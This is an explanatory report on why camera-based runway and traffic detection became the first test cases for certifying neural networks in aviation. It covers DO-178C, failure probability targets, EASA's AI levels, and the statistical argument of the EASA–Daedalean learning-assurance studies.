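# Camera-based runway and traffic detection as the first candidates for certified neural networks in aviation

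## How aircraft systems are certified and where neural networks do not fit

Runway detection software finds a runway in images from an aircraft's camera and computes the aircraft's position relative to it. Engineers call the systems built on it vision-based landing guidance. Traffic detection software uses camera images to find, classify and track other aircraft. Both now rely on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2019, regulators and companies have used these two functions to work out how a neural network could pass certification, a regulator's formal approval that an aircraft or its equipment meets the airworthiness rules.

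Four organisations did most of this work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's airworthiness rules and certifies aircraft under them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is its counterpart in the United States. Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, developed camera systems for aircraft and ran joint studies with both regulators. Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer, has flown a full-size airliner under camera guidance.

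### What pilots rely on today

In cloud or fog, an airliner usually finds the runway with an instrument landing system (ILS). An antenna array beyond the far end of the runway transmits two overlapping radio beams, one to each side of the centreline, each carrying a different tone. A receiver on the aircraft compares the two tones, which are equally strong only on the centreline. A second antenna, beside the touchdown zone, uses the same method vertically to mark a descent path of about three degrees. With the best ground and airborne equipment, an autopilot can use these signals to land in almost no visibility. But each runway direction needs its own regularly calibrated antennas, and most small airfields have none.

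Satellite guidance needs no antennas at the runway. The receiver works out its position from GPS or a similar constellation, and the aircraft follows a path stored in a database. Height from GPS alone is too uncertain for a low approach, and GPS gives no prompt warning when a satellite transmits bad data. Augmentation networks (WAAS in the United States, EGNOS in Europe) therefore measure the errors at surveyed ground stations and broadcast corrections and warnings. These let a suitably equipped aircraft descend to about 200 feet above some runways before the pilot has to see the ground. But the signals are weak, and someone with a transmitter can jam or imitate them.

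The main electronic aid for detecting other traffic is the transponder, a radio that answers an interrogation signal with the aircraft's identity and altitude. An airliner's collision avoidance system interrogates nearby transponders about once a second, calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay of its reply, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when two paths converge. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The system cannot detect non-cooperative traffic, which includes gliders, balloons, drones and older light aircraft that carry no working transponder or similar device. Most pilots can spot such traffic only by eye, and mid-air collisions still happen in clear weather. Pilots also rely on sight for the last part of nearly every landing.

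### Failure conditions and their probability targets

A company that wants approval for a new system starts by listing the ways each of the system's functions can fail. For landing guidance, the list would include a display that goes blank and a display that shows a plausible but wrong path. The wrong path is usually worse because the pilot has no reason to stop following it. The company then classifies each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard.

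The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the classes and their probabilities for large aeroplanes. It is an advisory circular, which is guidance that a manufacturer may follow or replace with another acceptable method. The parallel circular for small aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), has looser probability limits. It sorts small aeroplanes into four groups, and the table shows the lightest group, typically aeroplanes with one piston engine weighing 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) or less. The letters in the table are development assurance levels, which the next part explains.

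| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large aeroplanes: limit per flight hour | Large: level | Lightest aeroplanes: limit per flight hour | Lightest: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 10⁻⁴ | C |
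| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A | 10⁻⁶ | C |

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. As the FAA recounts, the British authority in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and split the budget equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA applied the same reasoning to light aircraft, using about one fatal accident in restricted visibility every 10,000 hours, a tenth of them due to systems, and about ten catastrophic failure conditions, and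 arrived at one in a million.

Manufacturers cannot check the stricter figure by flying, because a thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to build up a billion hours. The FAA tells applicants not to apply the probability values to a typical certification flight test, because the sample is too small. Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components and the way the design combines them. Even if the calculated figure is low enough, no single failure, however unlikely, may lead to a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

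### How DO-178C builds confidence in software

Failure rates make sense for parts that wear out, such as pumps and relays, but not for software, where a mistake causes the same error every time the triggering conditions arise. A developer can test every state of a simple system. For a complex system, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and lets the applicant use development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The required rigour depends on how severe the consequences of a malfunction could be.

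The letters in the table are development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes how each level has its own set of objectives. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. People who did not write the software must do some of the checks.

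Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* calls traceability the foundation of the standard. Developers break down what the system must do into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Testers derive their tests and the expected results from the requirements rather than the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that this structural coverage analysis shows either that the tests are adequate or where they need refining. If no test reaches a line of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

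The certification process produces an argument that everything the software does comes from a requirement, and that someone has checked the software against every requirement. It does not produce a failure probability. The argument depends on people being able to write down the function in small steps.

### What a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, with a large number of adjustable values called weights. In supervised learning, people label a collection of images with the right answers. A training program then sets the weights, without anyone choosing their individual values. It runs an image through the network, computes how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times.

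Engineers generally use convolutional networks for images. The basic element of these networks is a filter, a small grid of weights that the program slides across the picture. With a three-by-three filter, the program multiplies nine pixel values by the nine weights at each position and adds the products, so the result is large wherever the picture resembles the pattern in the filter. Each layer holds many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their results. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a pair of converging lines.

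For traffic detection, the output is usually a set of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around suspected objects, each with a class (such as "helicopter") and a confidence score. The network can miss an aircraft or report one that is not there. Lowering the score at which a box counts as a detection reduces misses but increases false reports. A rectangle is too crude for runway detection, so developers often have the network mark the runway's four corners, because the shape they form in the image depends on where the camera is.

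Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They use the test set for neither, so the error measured on it estimates how the network will perform on new images. Similar images have to go in the same set. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are nearly identical, so training the network on one and testing it on the other makes the test too easy.

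Developers freeze the weights of all the runway and traffic detectors in this report after training, so the networks do not keep learning in flight. EASA restricts its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models frozen at the time of approval, so the authority at least examines the same function that will fly.

### Where traceability breaks down

Suppose a landing-guidance system has to locate the four corners of the runway to within a few pixels, in daylight, from three kilometres away. A team following DO-178C would break this requirement into smaller ones. The later step of calculating a distance and an angle from the corners is straightforward because it uses perspective geometry. The team can write each formula as a requirement and implement it in a few lines of code, and an engineer can work out the expected result of each test by hand.

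To write low-level requirements for finding the runway's corners, engineers would have to define what a runway looks like in terms of pixel values. The definition would have to cover pale concrete and dark asphalt, wet and dry surfaces, painted stripes that are fresh or covered in tyre rubber, and runways beside a parallel taxiway of almost the same shape. Nobody has a complete definition like this, so the team trains a neural network on labelled photographs instead.

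The aircraft then carries a fairly short program that does the arithmetic and a file that may hold millions of weights. Engineers can trace the program to requirements well enough, but they can't do the same for the weights. No requirement explains why a particular weight is −0.037, and no engineer could tell a reviewer what would go wrong if it were −0.036. Structural coverage also stops being a useful measure of testing, because nearly every line of the arithmetic runs for every image. A test with a single photograph of an empty meadow could cover almost all the code without showing whether the network can detect a runway at dusk.

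Fixing a neural network also differs from fixing conventional software. If the network misses a wet runway during a test flight, the team has no faulty line of code to correct, so it adds pictures of wet runways and trains the network again. Retraining can change any of the weights, so the new network may miss a runway that the old one found.

EASA (2020) concluded that learning techniques "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches". *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviews the standards for systems, software and hardware and gives three reasons why they do not apply directly: data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and inspecting their internals reveals little. Conventional software that meets its requirements is also supposed to be right every time, whereas a trained network will be wrong on some fraction of images even if every step of its development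 went to plan. Developers can measure this error rate per image, but safety targets are set per flight hour, so someone has to justify the conversion.

EASA addresses this problem with learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence that a trained model will perform as required on data it has not seen. It shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training, and its W-shaped process adds steps for both to the usual development cycle.

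### EASA's three levels of AI

The amount of evidence a regulator wants also depends on the human's role. EASA sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1, the system assists a person by supplying information or suggesting options, and the person decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either with a human who monitors remotely and steps in when alerted (3A) or with no human involved (3B).

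A screen that outlines the runway for the pilot is Level 1, an advisory use and the one most early proposals describe. A system that decides at the last permitted height whether to land or go around, with a pilot able to overrule it, is Level 2. An autonomous system, whose output feeds a flight computer without a pilot checking it, is Level 3. EASA's detailed guidance long stopped at Level 2, but a June 2026 draft extended it to Level 3 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI regulations.

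The AI level and the development assurance level measure different things. A Level 1 display can still cause serious harm if it misleads a pilot who trusts it. But keeping a pilot involved helps the applicant. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew errors, and allows a safety analysis to assume that the crew will deal with a failure if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. With a camera system, the crew must recognise that the guidance is wrong, which is much easier with the runway in plain view than in haze.

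EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components that contain nothing at level A or B, and it does not allow the level to be lowered for items within them. On a large aeroplane, this rules out neural networks in any role that requires the level of assurance set for hazardous or catastrophic failures. On the lightest aeroplanes, the FAA typically requires only level C for a primary system, even if its failure could be catastrophic. If EASA assigns levels in the same way, it could accept a neural-network landing aid on a four-seater that it would not accept on an airliner.

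## Why runway and traffic detection were chosen first

The regulators began with small aircraft. EASA and Daedalean used runway detection as the example in their first joint study (July 2019 to March 2020) and traffic detection in their second (July 2020 to May 2021). The FAA started a project with Daedalean in September 2020, also on runway detection. The published reasons for these choices are safety, how well machine learning suits camera images, and the modest stakes of starting with private flying. Daedalean was also developing both functions as products, which probably mattered as much as any of these reasons.

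### The accident figures for landing

The FAA project's report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), bases its case for runway detection on accident statistics. It states that 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, with about 20% involving human error, and that more than 90% of accidents happen in good visibility. It concludes that a system that reduces human error in clear-weather landings could significantly improve safety.

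The 41% figure comes from EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2020* (2020), which covers privately flown aeroplanes under 5,700 kg registered in EASA's member states. The figure is correct, but it includes serious incidents as well as accidents. In 2019, 183 of the 448 events that EASA sorted by phase of flight happened during landing. Over the previous ten years, the share was 44%.

The 20% figure is less reliable because it covers all phases of flight, not just landing. EASA found human-factors entries in about a fifth of reports, but warned that investigators often record such entries only in their final report. The true share is probably much higher. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, cited 78% of the pilots in its 1995 accidents as a cause or contributing factor.

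The "more than 90 percent" also comes from that year's data, published in the NTSB's *U.S. General Aviation, Calendar Year 1995* (1998). The figure was 26 years old when Balduzzi and colleagues used it, and it is a poor measure of risk. Private pilots do most of their flying in good weather, so most of their accidents would happen then even if each hour of flying were safer. Accidents in cloud or fog were also far more likely to kill someone (68%, against 16% in good visibility). Together with the total number of fatal accidents, these percentages imply that about a quarter of fatal accidents happened in conditions where Daedalean's system is not meant to work.

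Most landing accidents are survivable. EASA says that aircraft often run off the runway, but with a low risk of death or serious injury. It ranks aircraft upset, in which the pilot loses control in the air, as the greatest danger. American figures for 2020 show the same pattern. Landing accidents were the most common type but contributed the fewest deaths, according to AVweb's *Nall Report Finds Overall Accident Rate Decreased In 2020*. So many of the accidents in the 41% damaged the aircraft, but relatively few killed anyone.

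### How many accidents a camera could prevent

A camera could prevent only some of these landing accidents. The NTSB recorded the first event in each accident for all 2,078 aircraft involved in accidents in 1995, which allows a rough estimate of how many. The table's last column is a judgement about each type of event and does not come from the NTSB.

| First event | Aircraft | Share | Could a camera system help? |
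|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoot (touching down short of the runway) | 30 | 1.4% | Often, by showing that the aircraft is below the correct path |
| Overrun (running off the far end) | 74 | 3.6% | Sometimes, by showing that the approach is too high |
| Hard landing | 96 | 4.6% | Occasionally, if a poor approach led to it |
| Loss of control on the ground | 206 | 9.9% | Hardly ever |
| Mid-air collision | 29 | 1.4% | Often, with traffic detection |
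| Engine or propeller trouble | 616 | 29.6% | No |

Undershoots and overruns together account for 5% of the aircraft. Including every hard landing brings the total to just under 10%, but that overstates how many accidents a display showing the way to the runway could help prevent, because pilots usually cause hard landings in the last few seconds, while levelling off above the runway. Loss of control on the ground is the largest group that looks like a landing problem, but such a display does not help a pilot keep the wheels straight in a gust. Crosswinds and gusts were among the weather factors that investigators cited most often in non-fatal accidents.

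The estimate also misses some accidents. Another 289 aircraft hit terrain or an object in flight and 272 went out of control in the air, but the NTSB's list of first events does not show how many were approaching a runway. EASA lists poor management of the approach path as a contributor to aircraft upset. A pilot who gets too low and slow and then raises the nose can stall, so steady guidance might prevent a few of the deadliest accidents. This is speculation, because Balduzzi and colleagues measured the guidance's accuracy, not whether pilots landed better with it.

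A light aircraft can carry an ILS receiver or a satellite navigation receiver that uses correction signals, so the claim that general aviation has no instruments to assist in landing overstates the gap in the market. The stronger argument for a camera is that, unlike an ILS, it needs nothing installed on the ground.

### The case for traffic detection

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the current edition of the second EASA–Daedalean study, gives three reasons for choosing traffic detection: it could make flying safer, is about as complex as the machine-learning products expected to follow, and could help make aircraft more autonomous.

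They cite no accident figures for the first reason, but the figures support it fairly well. Mid-air collisions are rare but often deadly. The NTSB counted 29 aircraft in mid-air collisions in 1995, and 16 of them were in fatal accidents, compared with about a fifth of all the aircraft in its data. In Europe, the worst accident of 2019 involving a small private aeroplane was a collision with a helicopter in Italy that killed seven people. EASA also reports four fatal accidents involving commercial helicopters that year. Two were collisions with small aeroplanes, and in another a paraglider crashed after a near miss with a helicopter.

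The proposed system needs nothing from the aircraft it is looking for, so it could detect non-cooperative traffic such as paragliders. Its designers intend it to supplement existing collision-avoidance equipment. It would still miss some threats, because it covers only 220 degrees horizontally, leaving a 140-degree gap behind its own aircraft, and is meant for use only in daylight and at least 300 feet above the ground.

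The second reason is complexity, which favors a different kind of function than safety does. EASA wanted lessons that would carry over to other products, so a harder function was more useful, even though a simple one would be easier to approve. Traffic detection is harder than runway detection. A runway stays where it is and looks roughly as the airport chart suggests, while a traffic detector has to find an unknown number of moving objects, some only a few pixels wide in a 12-megapixel image.

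The autonomy argument is the strongest of the three, though it concerns future aircraft more than today's. If no pilot is aboard, a sensor has to look out for gliders and balloons. Daedalean made the same argument for landing. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) describes visual landing as one of the building blocks of full autonomy, with pilot assistance as its purpose for now. But the two purposes need different evidence. A pilot's aid can be useful if it spots some aircraft the pilot would have missed, provided it does not distract or mislead, while a replacement for the pilot has to find nearly everything the pilot would have found.

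### Why the functions suit a neural network

Unlike some functions that could use a neural network, runway and traffic detection need one, because nobody can fully describe what a runway or an aircraft looks like. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre in California that worked on the company's landing project, adds in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* that hand-made rules of thumb fail too easily outside controlled surroundings. An applicant can therefore give a regulator a good reason why it cannot use ordinary software.

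Engineers can also check whether the network's output is correct. A person can mark the corners of a runway in a photograph, or a team can use the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's position and attitude to calculate where the corners should appear. EASA suggests comparing the system's output with GPS and, where available, ILS. With these references, engineers can measure the error in pixels, metres or degrees.

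The reference data have errors of their own. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public set of runway images, reports that an open database of runway corners could be wrong by several metres or more. Reference values for traffic are even harder to obtain. A person can draw a rectangle around a distant glider, but the system is also supposed to report the glider's distance, size and time to collision, and no radio signal from the glider gives the true values.

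Developers can also give the neural network a narrow job. In the traffic system described by Cima and colleagues, the network receives a 512 × 512 pixel piece of a single image, returns bounding boxes, and has no memory. A tracker written as conventional software links the boxes from successive images, discards detections that do not persist and fills short gaps. Trackers can also use machine learning, but Cima and colleagues kept theirs conventional to make the safety analysis easier. The landing system has a similar division between neural networks and ordinary geometry. Each network is therefore a fixed function from image to answer, which is much easier for a regulator to test than a network that also plans the flight.

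Cameras also fail for different reasons from satellite receivers, so a camera can still work when GPS is jammed, and GPS can still work when fog blocks the camera's view. One goal of the FAA project was to find out whether camera guidance could serve as a backup when GPS is jammed, falsified or unavailable. However, EASA lists receiving GPS and terrain data among the landing system's functions, so a developer would have to show that the guidance still works without them.

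Finally, a pilot can take over. The landing system is meant for daylight and good visibility, when the pilot can also see the runway. Daedalean's prototype display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so the pilot can quickly check whether they are in the right place. The traffic system can show a small picture of each aircraft it has detected, which helps the pilot recognize false alarms quickly. These pictures can't reveal an aircraft that the system missed, so the pilot still has to look out of the window. If an empty screen leads pilots to do this less, they lose part of the protection that was supposed to make the system acceptable.

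Relying on the pilot as a fallback also limits the benefit of guidance, because guidance is safest to introduce when the pilot can see the runway clearly and so needs it least.

### A low-risk start in private aircraft

Balduzzi and colleagues describe landing guidance for private aircraft as a "low-risk first implementation" of AI. They mean aircraft flown under Part 91, the American operating rules that cover most private flying. These aircraft usually carry few people, and the FAA's safety targets for the lightest of them are much looser than those for airliners.

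These applications are "low-risk" only in relative terms. In its worked example, EASA assumed that even the advisory version could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class. A version connected to the autopilot could contribute to more severe failures.

The FAA project also aimed to inform the requirements for neural networks in non-required safety enhancing equipment (NORSEE). This category covers devices that aircraft are not required to carry but that may make them safer, and the FAA can approve them through a simpler process than required equipment. A new kind of pilot's aid fits the category well because the aircraft is legal and flyable without it, so the pilot can switch it off if it malfunctions.

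That makes NORSEE a sensible place to gain experience with a new technology, but approving an optional display would not show that it is good enough to land an aircraft in fog or to replace equipment that the rules require. The plan to use the camera as a backup for GPS is also in some tension with its being optional, because a pilot who sets off expecting it to cover for a GPS failure is relying on it.

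### Daedalean's part in the choice

The choice of runway and traffic detection reflects Daedalean's work, not a survey by regulators of every possible use of machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues call landing guidance a specific example "proposed by Daedalean", in a report that Daedalean itself wrote under an FAA contract. Cima and colleagues note that traffic detection "is also one of Daedalean's products".

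EASA's way of working encouraged the choice of runway and traffic detection. It ran both studies as innovation partnership contracts, which give a company access to the agency's expertise and let the agency see a new technology early enough to adapt its rules. The company brings the technology, so EASA studies what the company is building. To illustrate its Level 2 guidance, EASA found no compelling example outside research, so it used an imaginary cockpit assistant called Proxima.

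Daedalean had commercial reasons to take part. By 2021 it was working with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring machine-learning products to market. AIN, an aviation news service, reported that Avidyne would offer a camera system called PilotEye for existing light aircraft, and that Daedalean had published a plan to reach autonomous flight by 2028. On its website, Daedalean describes the studies with EASA and the FAA as important groundwork for certifying neural networks.

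This doesn't make the technical arguments wrong, but the company with the most to gain assembled the safety statistics, which may explain why the 41% appears without the low death rate that goes with it. The best evidence that runway detection is a good test case is that others also chose it. Airbus had started its own work on camera-based landing in 2018, with autonomous airliners as a goal. In 2022 the French researchers behind LARD chose landing too. They argued that the eye is a pilot's main sensor for landing and that automation could help a single pilot, or take over from one who falls ill. Their choice was not entirely independent, since Pagetti and colleagues cite Daedalean's system as a sign of growing interest at the time.

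### The other candidates

Researchers in DEEL, a French and Canadian programme on trustworthy machine learning, had started with a different function, the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its designers calculated in advance which way the drone should turn in each of a vast number of encounters, and stored the answers in a table. The table takes up a lot of memory, so other researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. Specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a program behaves, were testing their methods on these networks before EASA and Daedalean began their first study. Pagetti and colleagues write that ACAS Xu will appear as an example in ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aviation.

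ACAS Xu is much easier to analyse than a camera system. Each of its networks takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's speeds, whereas a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432. Engineers can also look up the intended answer in the table. But because the table is a complete specification and the network only saves memory, ACAS Xu is a poor test of the main difficulty, which is approving a function that nobody can specify in full. DEEL moved to landing in 2022 because it wanted a more challenging problem.

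Boeing's auto-taxi project with EASA automates more than either camera function. EASA describes an experimental system that processes the ground controller's spoken instructions, reads them back, plans a route across the airport, and then steers, accelerates and brakes the aircraft. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Boeing planned to add cameras to help identify obstacles. The crew can override the system at any time. Because the aircraft is on the ground, it can usually stop when something goes wrong.

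If auto-taxi were the first case, a regulator would have to consider speech recognition, planning, obstacle detection and control together. EASA places the system at Level 2 because it acts on the aircraft as well as informing the crew. Its radio replies also raised a question of authority, because the system reads back the controller's instructions without waiting for a pilot's approval.

A more modest alternative is software that recognizes the next radio frequency in a controller's message and suggests it to the pilot for confirmation. The pilot has usually heard the same message and can reject a wrong number. If low risk had been the only criterion, this software would have been at least as good a starting point as landing guidance. EASA covers it in about a page and warns that pilots may come to rely on it too much. It saves a little work and may prevent some misunderstandings, but it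 contributes much less to autonomous flight, and EASA names no company developing it.

Runway detection came first mainly as a regulator's case study. It was the subject of one of the first projects under EASA's AI roadmap and in April 2021 became a worked example in the agency's first draft guidance on machine learning. Traffic detection has been less prominent. Cima and colleagues expected EASA to add it to the guidance, but it is not among the four aircraft examples in the 2024 edition, which are landing guidance, radio frequencies, auto-taxi and Proxima. Neither joint study promised a certificate, and the second explicitly rules out any expectation of one.

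The label "low-risk" no longer fits runway guidance. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a closely related function at level A, the most demanding assurance level.

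## The 2020 EASA–Daedalean study: a statistical argument for runway detection

DO-178C gives developers no way to show that a trained network will work on images it was not trained on. EASA and Daedalean looked for one in their first joint study, which aimed to "examine the challenges posed by the use of neural networks in aviation". They published 104 of the 135 pages of the resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). According to Cima and colleagues, most of the report applies to any kind of supervised learning, and landing guidance is the running example.

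The central idea resembles sampling in a factory. A manufacturer that cannot test every bolt to destruction tests a random sample and calculates how bad the rest could plausibly be. For a neural network, this calculation gives a generalisation bound, which limits, with a stated confidence, how far the average error on new images can exceed the measured error. EASA and Daedalean designed the W-shaped development process to make the calculation valid.

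In slides for an industry symposium that November, EASA (2020) summarised the findings in two conclusions: a generalisation guarantee is crucial to learning assurance, and traditional methods of safety assessment work for neural networks with some adaptations. A trade magazine, Aviation Today (2021), later wrote that the study had established that neural networks are technically feasible in safety-critical avionics. That is generous, because the study proposed a process and an argument but did not put a finished product through them. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their FAA project, a year later, as the first practical application of the process. EASA was more careful when it announced the report, calling the process a "key enabler" for certification but saying that the work rested on certain assumptions and a single use case.

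### The landing system

The example system has a camera, a processing unit and a cockpit display. In EASA's breakdown, a neural network finds the runway in the image, and conventional software tracks it from frame to frame and crops the image around it. A neural network then works out the runway's geometry from the cropped image. Conventional software converts the geometry into a position, smooths successive positions with a filter, and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

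The argument requires an exact description of the network's possible inputs. EASA defines these as the 512 × 512 colour images that a specific camera on the aircraft's nose could capture over a given region of the world, under stated conditions. These conditions, which together make up the operational design domain (ODD), include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, descent angle, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the image.

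### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually draw their process as a V. Down the left side, they divide what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system, and then for each item of software and hardware. They build the items at the bottom. Up the right side, they test the items, the systems and finally the aircraft against those requirements. EASA and Daedalean added a second dip, turning the V into a W. The first dip ends with a trained network on a development computer, and the second ends with the version that will fly. At the peak between them, developers thoroughly examine the trained network.

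The process starts with requirements management, as usual. The team sets requirements for the whole landing system, then assigns some of them to the network, such as how accurately it must locate the runway and in what conditions. Existing standards cover this step well, as they do the last step, when the team checks the complete system against its requirements.

The data management step produces a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) and three sets of labelled images, for training, validation and testing. For runway detection, annotators mark the four corners of the runway in every image. Because the images take the place of the missing low-level requirements, EASA and Daedalean borrowed from DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical databases, which requires accuracy, completeness and traceability. For images, accuracy means small labelling errors, completeness means enough images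 from the right mix of conditions, and traceability means a record of every change to an image after it was taken.

In learning process management, which comes before training, the team chooses the candidate network designs, the training settings, and the error measures with their target values. Choosing the measures and targets early prevents the team from picking whichever measure makes the finished network look best. DO-178C has no error targets of this kind.

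EASA suggests measuring runway detection by precision (the share of reported runways that are real) and recall (the share of real runways that the network reports). The Jaccard distance measures how well a bounding box fits. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,800 pixels and together cover 2,200, so the distance is 1 − 1,800/2,200, or about 0.18. A small distance does not guarantee good guidance, because the position calculation depends on the runway's edges and corners inside the box. The team has to show that its chosen measure is related to where the aircraft ends up.

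Model training takes the place of writing code. It produces one candidate network and a record of every experiment, including its purpose and settings. The record must show that the developers used the same error measures throughout and that no test image entered the training or validation sets. EASA also expects developers to repeat the training with slightly different data. If the results barely change, the network does not depend on a handful of images.

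During **learning process verification**, the team runs the candidate network on the test set, measures its error, and looks for patterns in its failures, such as one runway that the network always places too far left. The team then uses these failures in the safety assessment. This step serves the same purpose as code review and structural coverage for ordinary software.

**Model implementation.** Developers train networks on racks of graphics processors that are impractical to install in a light aircraft. To fit the network onto flight hardware, they may round its weights to fewer digits or delete the ones that contribute least. These changes can alter the network's outputs, whereas a compiler is supposed to preserve the behaviour of ordinary code.

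**Inference model verification and integration.** Inference means running a network after training. The team measures the error again on the version that will fly, and checks its speed and memory use as for any avionics software. It also examines how the network's errors pass through the filter into the guidance.

In the last step, independent data and learning verification, the team confirms that the test images were not used in development and that the data match the requirements. The 2020 report called this step "data verification". Conventional development includes independent reviews of code and tests, but no check that would catch a badly chosen set of photographs.

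A team can return to earlier steps. If its network performs badly, for example, it may collect more pictures, provided it works out how this affects the statistical guarantee. The 2020 study treated the two halves of the W unevenly. According to Cima and colleagues, it considered performance guarantees mostly in the abstract, separately from the computers used for training and flight, and left the hardware questions to the second study.

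### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer has correctly identified the ODD.
2. The design images and the images captured in flight are independent draws from that ODD, with the same mix of conditions.
3. Nobody used the test images to train or choose the network.
4. Therefore, with high confidence, the network's average error in flight is at most slightly higher than the error measured on the test set.

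In symbols, the conclusion is:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here x is an image and f(x) is the correct answer for it, such as the true positions of the runway's corners. The network's answer is f̂(x), and m is the chosen measure of the difference between the two. E[…] is the average over every image the camera could capture within the ODD, with common images counting more than rare ones. Nobody can measure this average directly. E_in is the average error over the images the developer has, and ε is the safety margin. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the developer happened to draw an unusually easy set of images.

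Balduzzi and colleagues state the general version with E_in measured on the training images. That version is much harder to prove because training adjusts the weights to make that error small. The rest of this argument uses a fixed network and a separate test set.

Developers have to use a label that somebody attached to the image in place of f(x). Annotators' random mistakes partly cancel out, but shared ones do not. Suppose every annotator marks the corners of a 30-metre-wide runway one metre inside the true edge. The network learns to do the same, and testing reveals no error because the test set was labelled in the same way. But the landing system uses the runway's known width to calculate distance, so it would treat 28 metres as 30 and overestimate the distance by 7%, or about 200 metres when the aircraft is 3 kilometres away. EASA's remedy is to have several people label and check the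 images independently and to compare the labels with other sources of data. This should catch careless mistakes, but it could miss a mistake in the written labelling instructions.

### How many images the calculation needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of images for any error measure that lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed network and n independent new images, the probability that the true average error exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives:

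n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the developer scores each image 1 if the network's error exceeds a set tolerance and 0 otherwise, and wants a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001). Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.908) by 2ε² (0.0002) gives about 34,500 images. If the network fails on 2% of them, the developer can claim a true failure rate below 3%. The confidence applies to the procedure, meaning that if many developers each drew a test set this way, at most one in a thousand would make a false claim.

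The main attraction of the statistical approach is that the formula does not depend on the size of the image. A network that takes five numbers as input needs as many test examples as one that takes 786,432 to support the same claim about the average.

But a margin of one percentage point is far too wide for measuring a rare failure. Shrinking it to 0.01 percentage points would take 10,000 times as many images, or about 345 million. A developer needs far fewer if the network makes no mistakes on the test set. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n images would be 0.9999ⁿ. This drops below one in a thousand at about 69,000 images, so a developer who sees no failures in that many can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A test that allows one failure needs about 92,000 images.

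Collecting and labeling 34,500 images is practical. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, recorded at six frames per second, and six weeks of work by 20 professional annotators. At that pace, the annotators could label 34,500 in about a day.

The result is a long way from a certification target. At six frames per second, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 images means about two bad images per hour, while the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure on the lightest aeroplanes is one in 100,000 hours. A single bad image does not necessarily endanger anyone, because the filter may reject it. The bound covers only one component, so the developer has to show how that component's errors affect the whole system.

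### Has the developer identified the right conditions?

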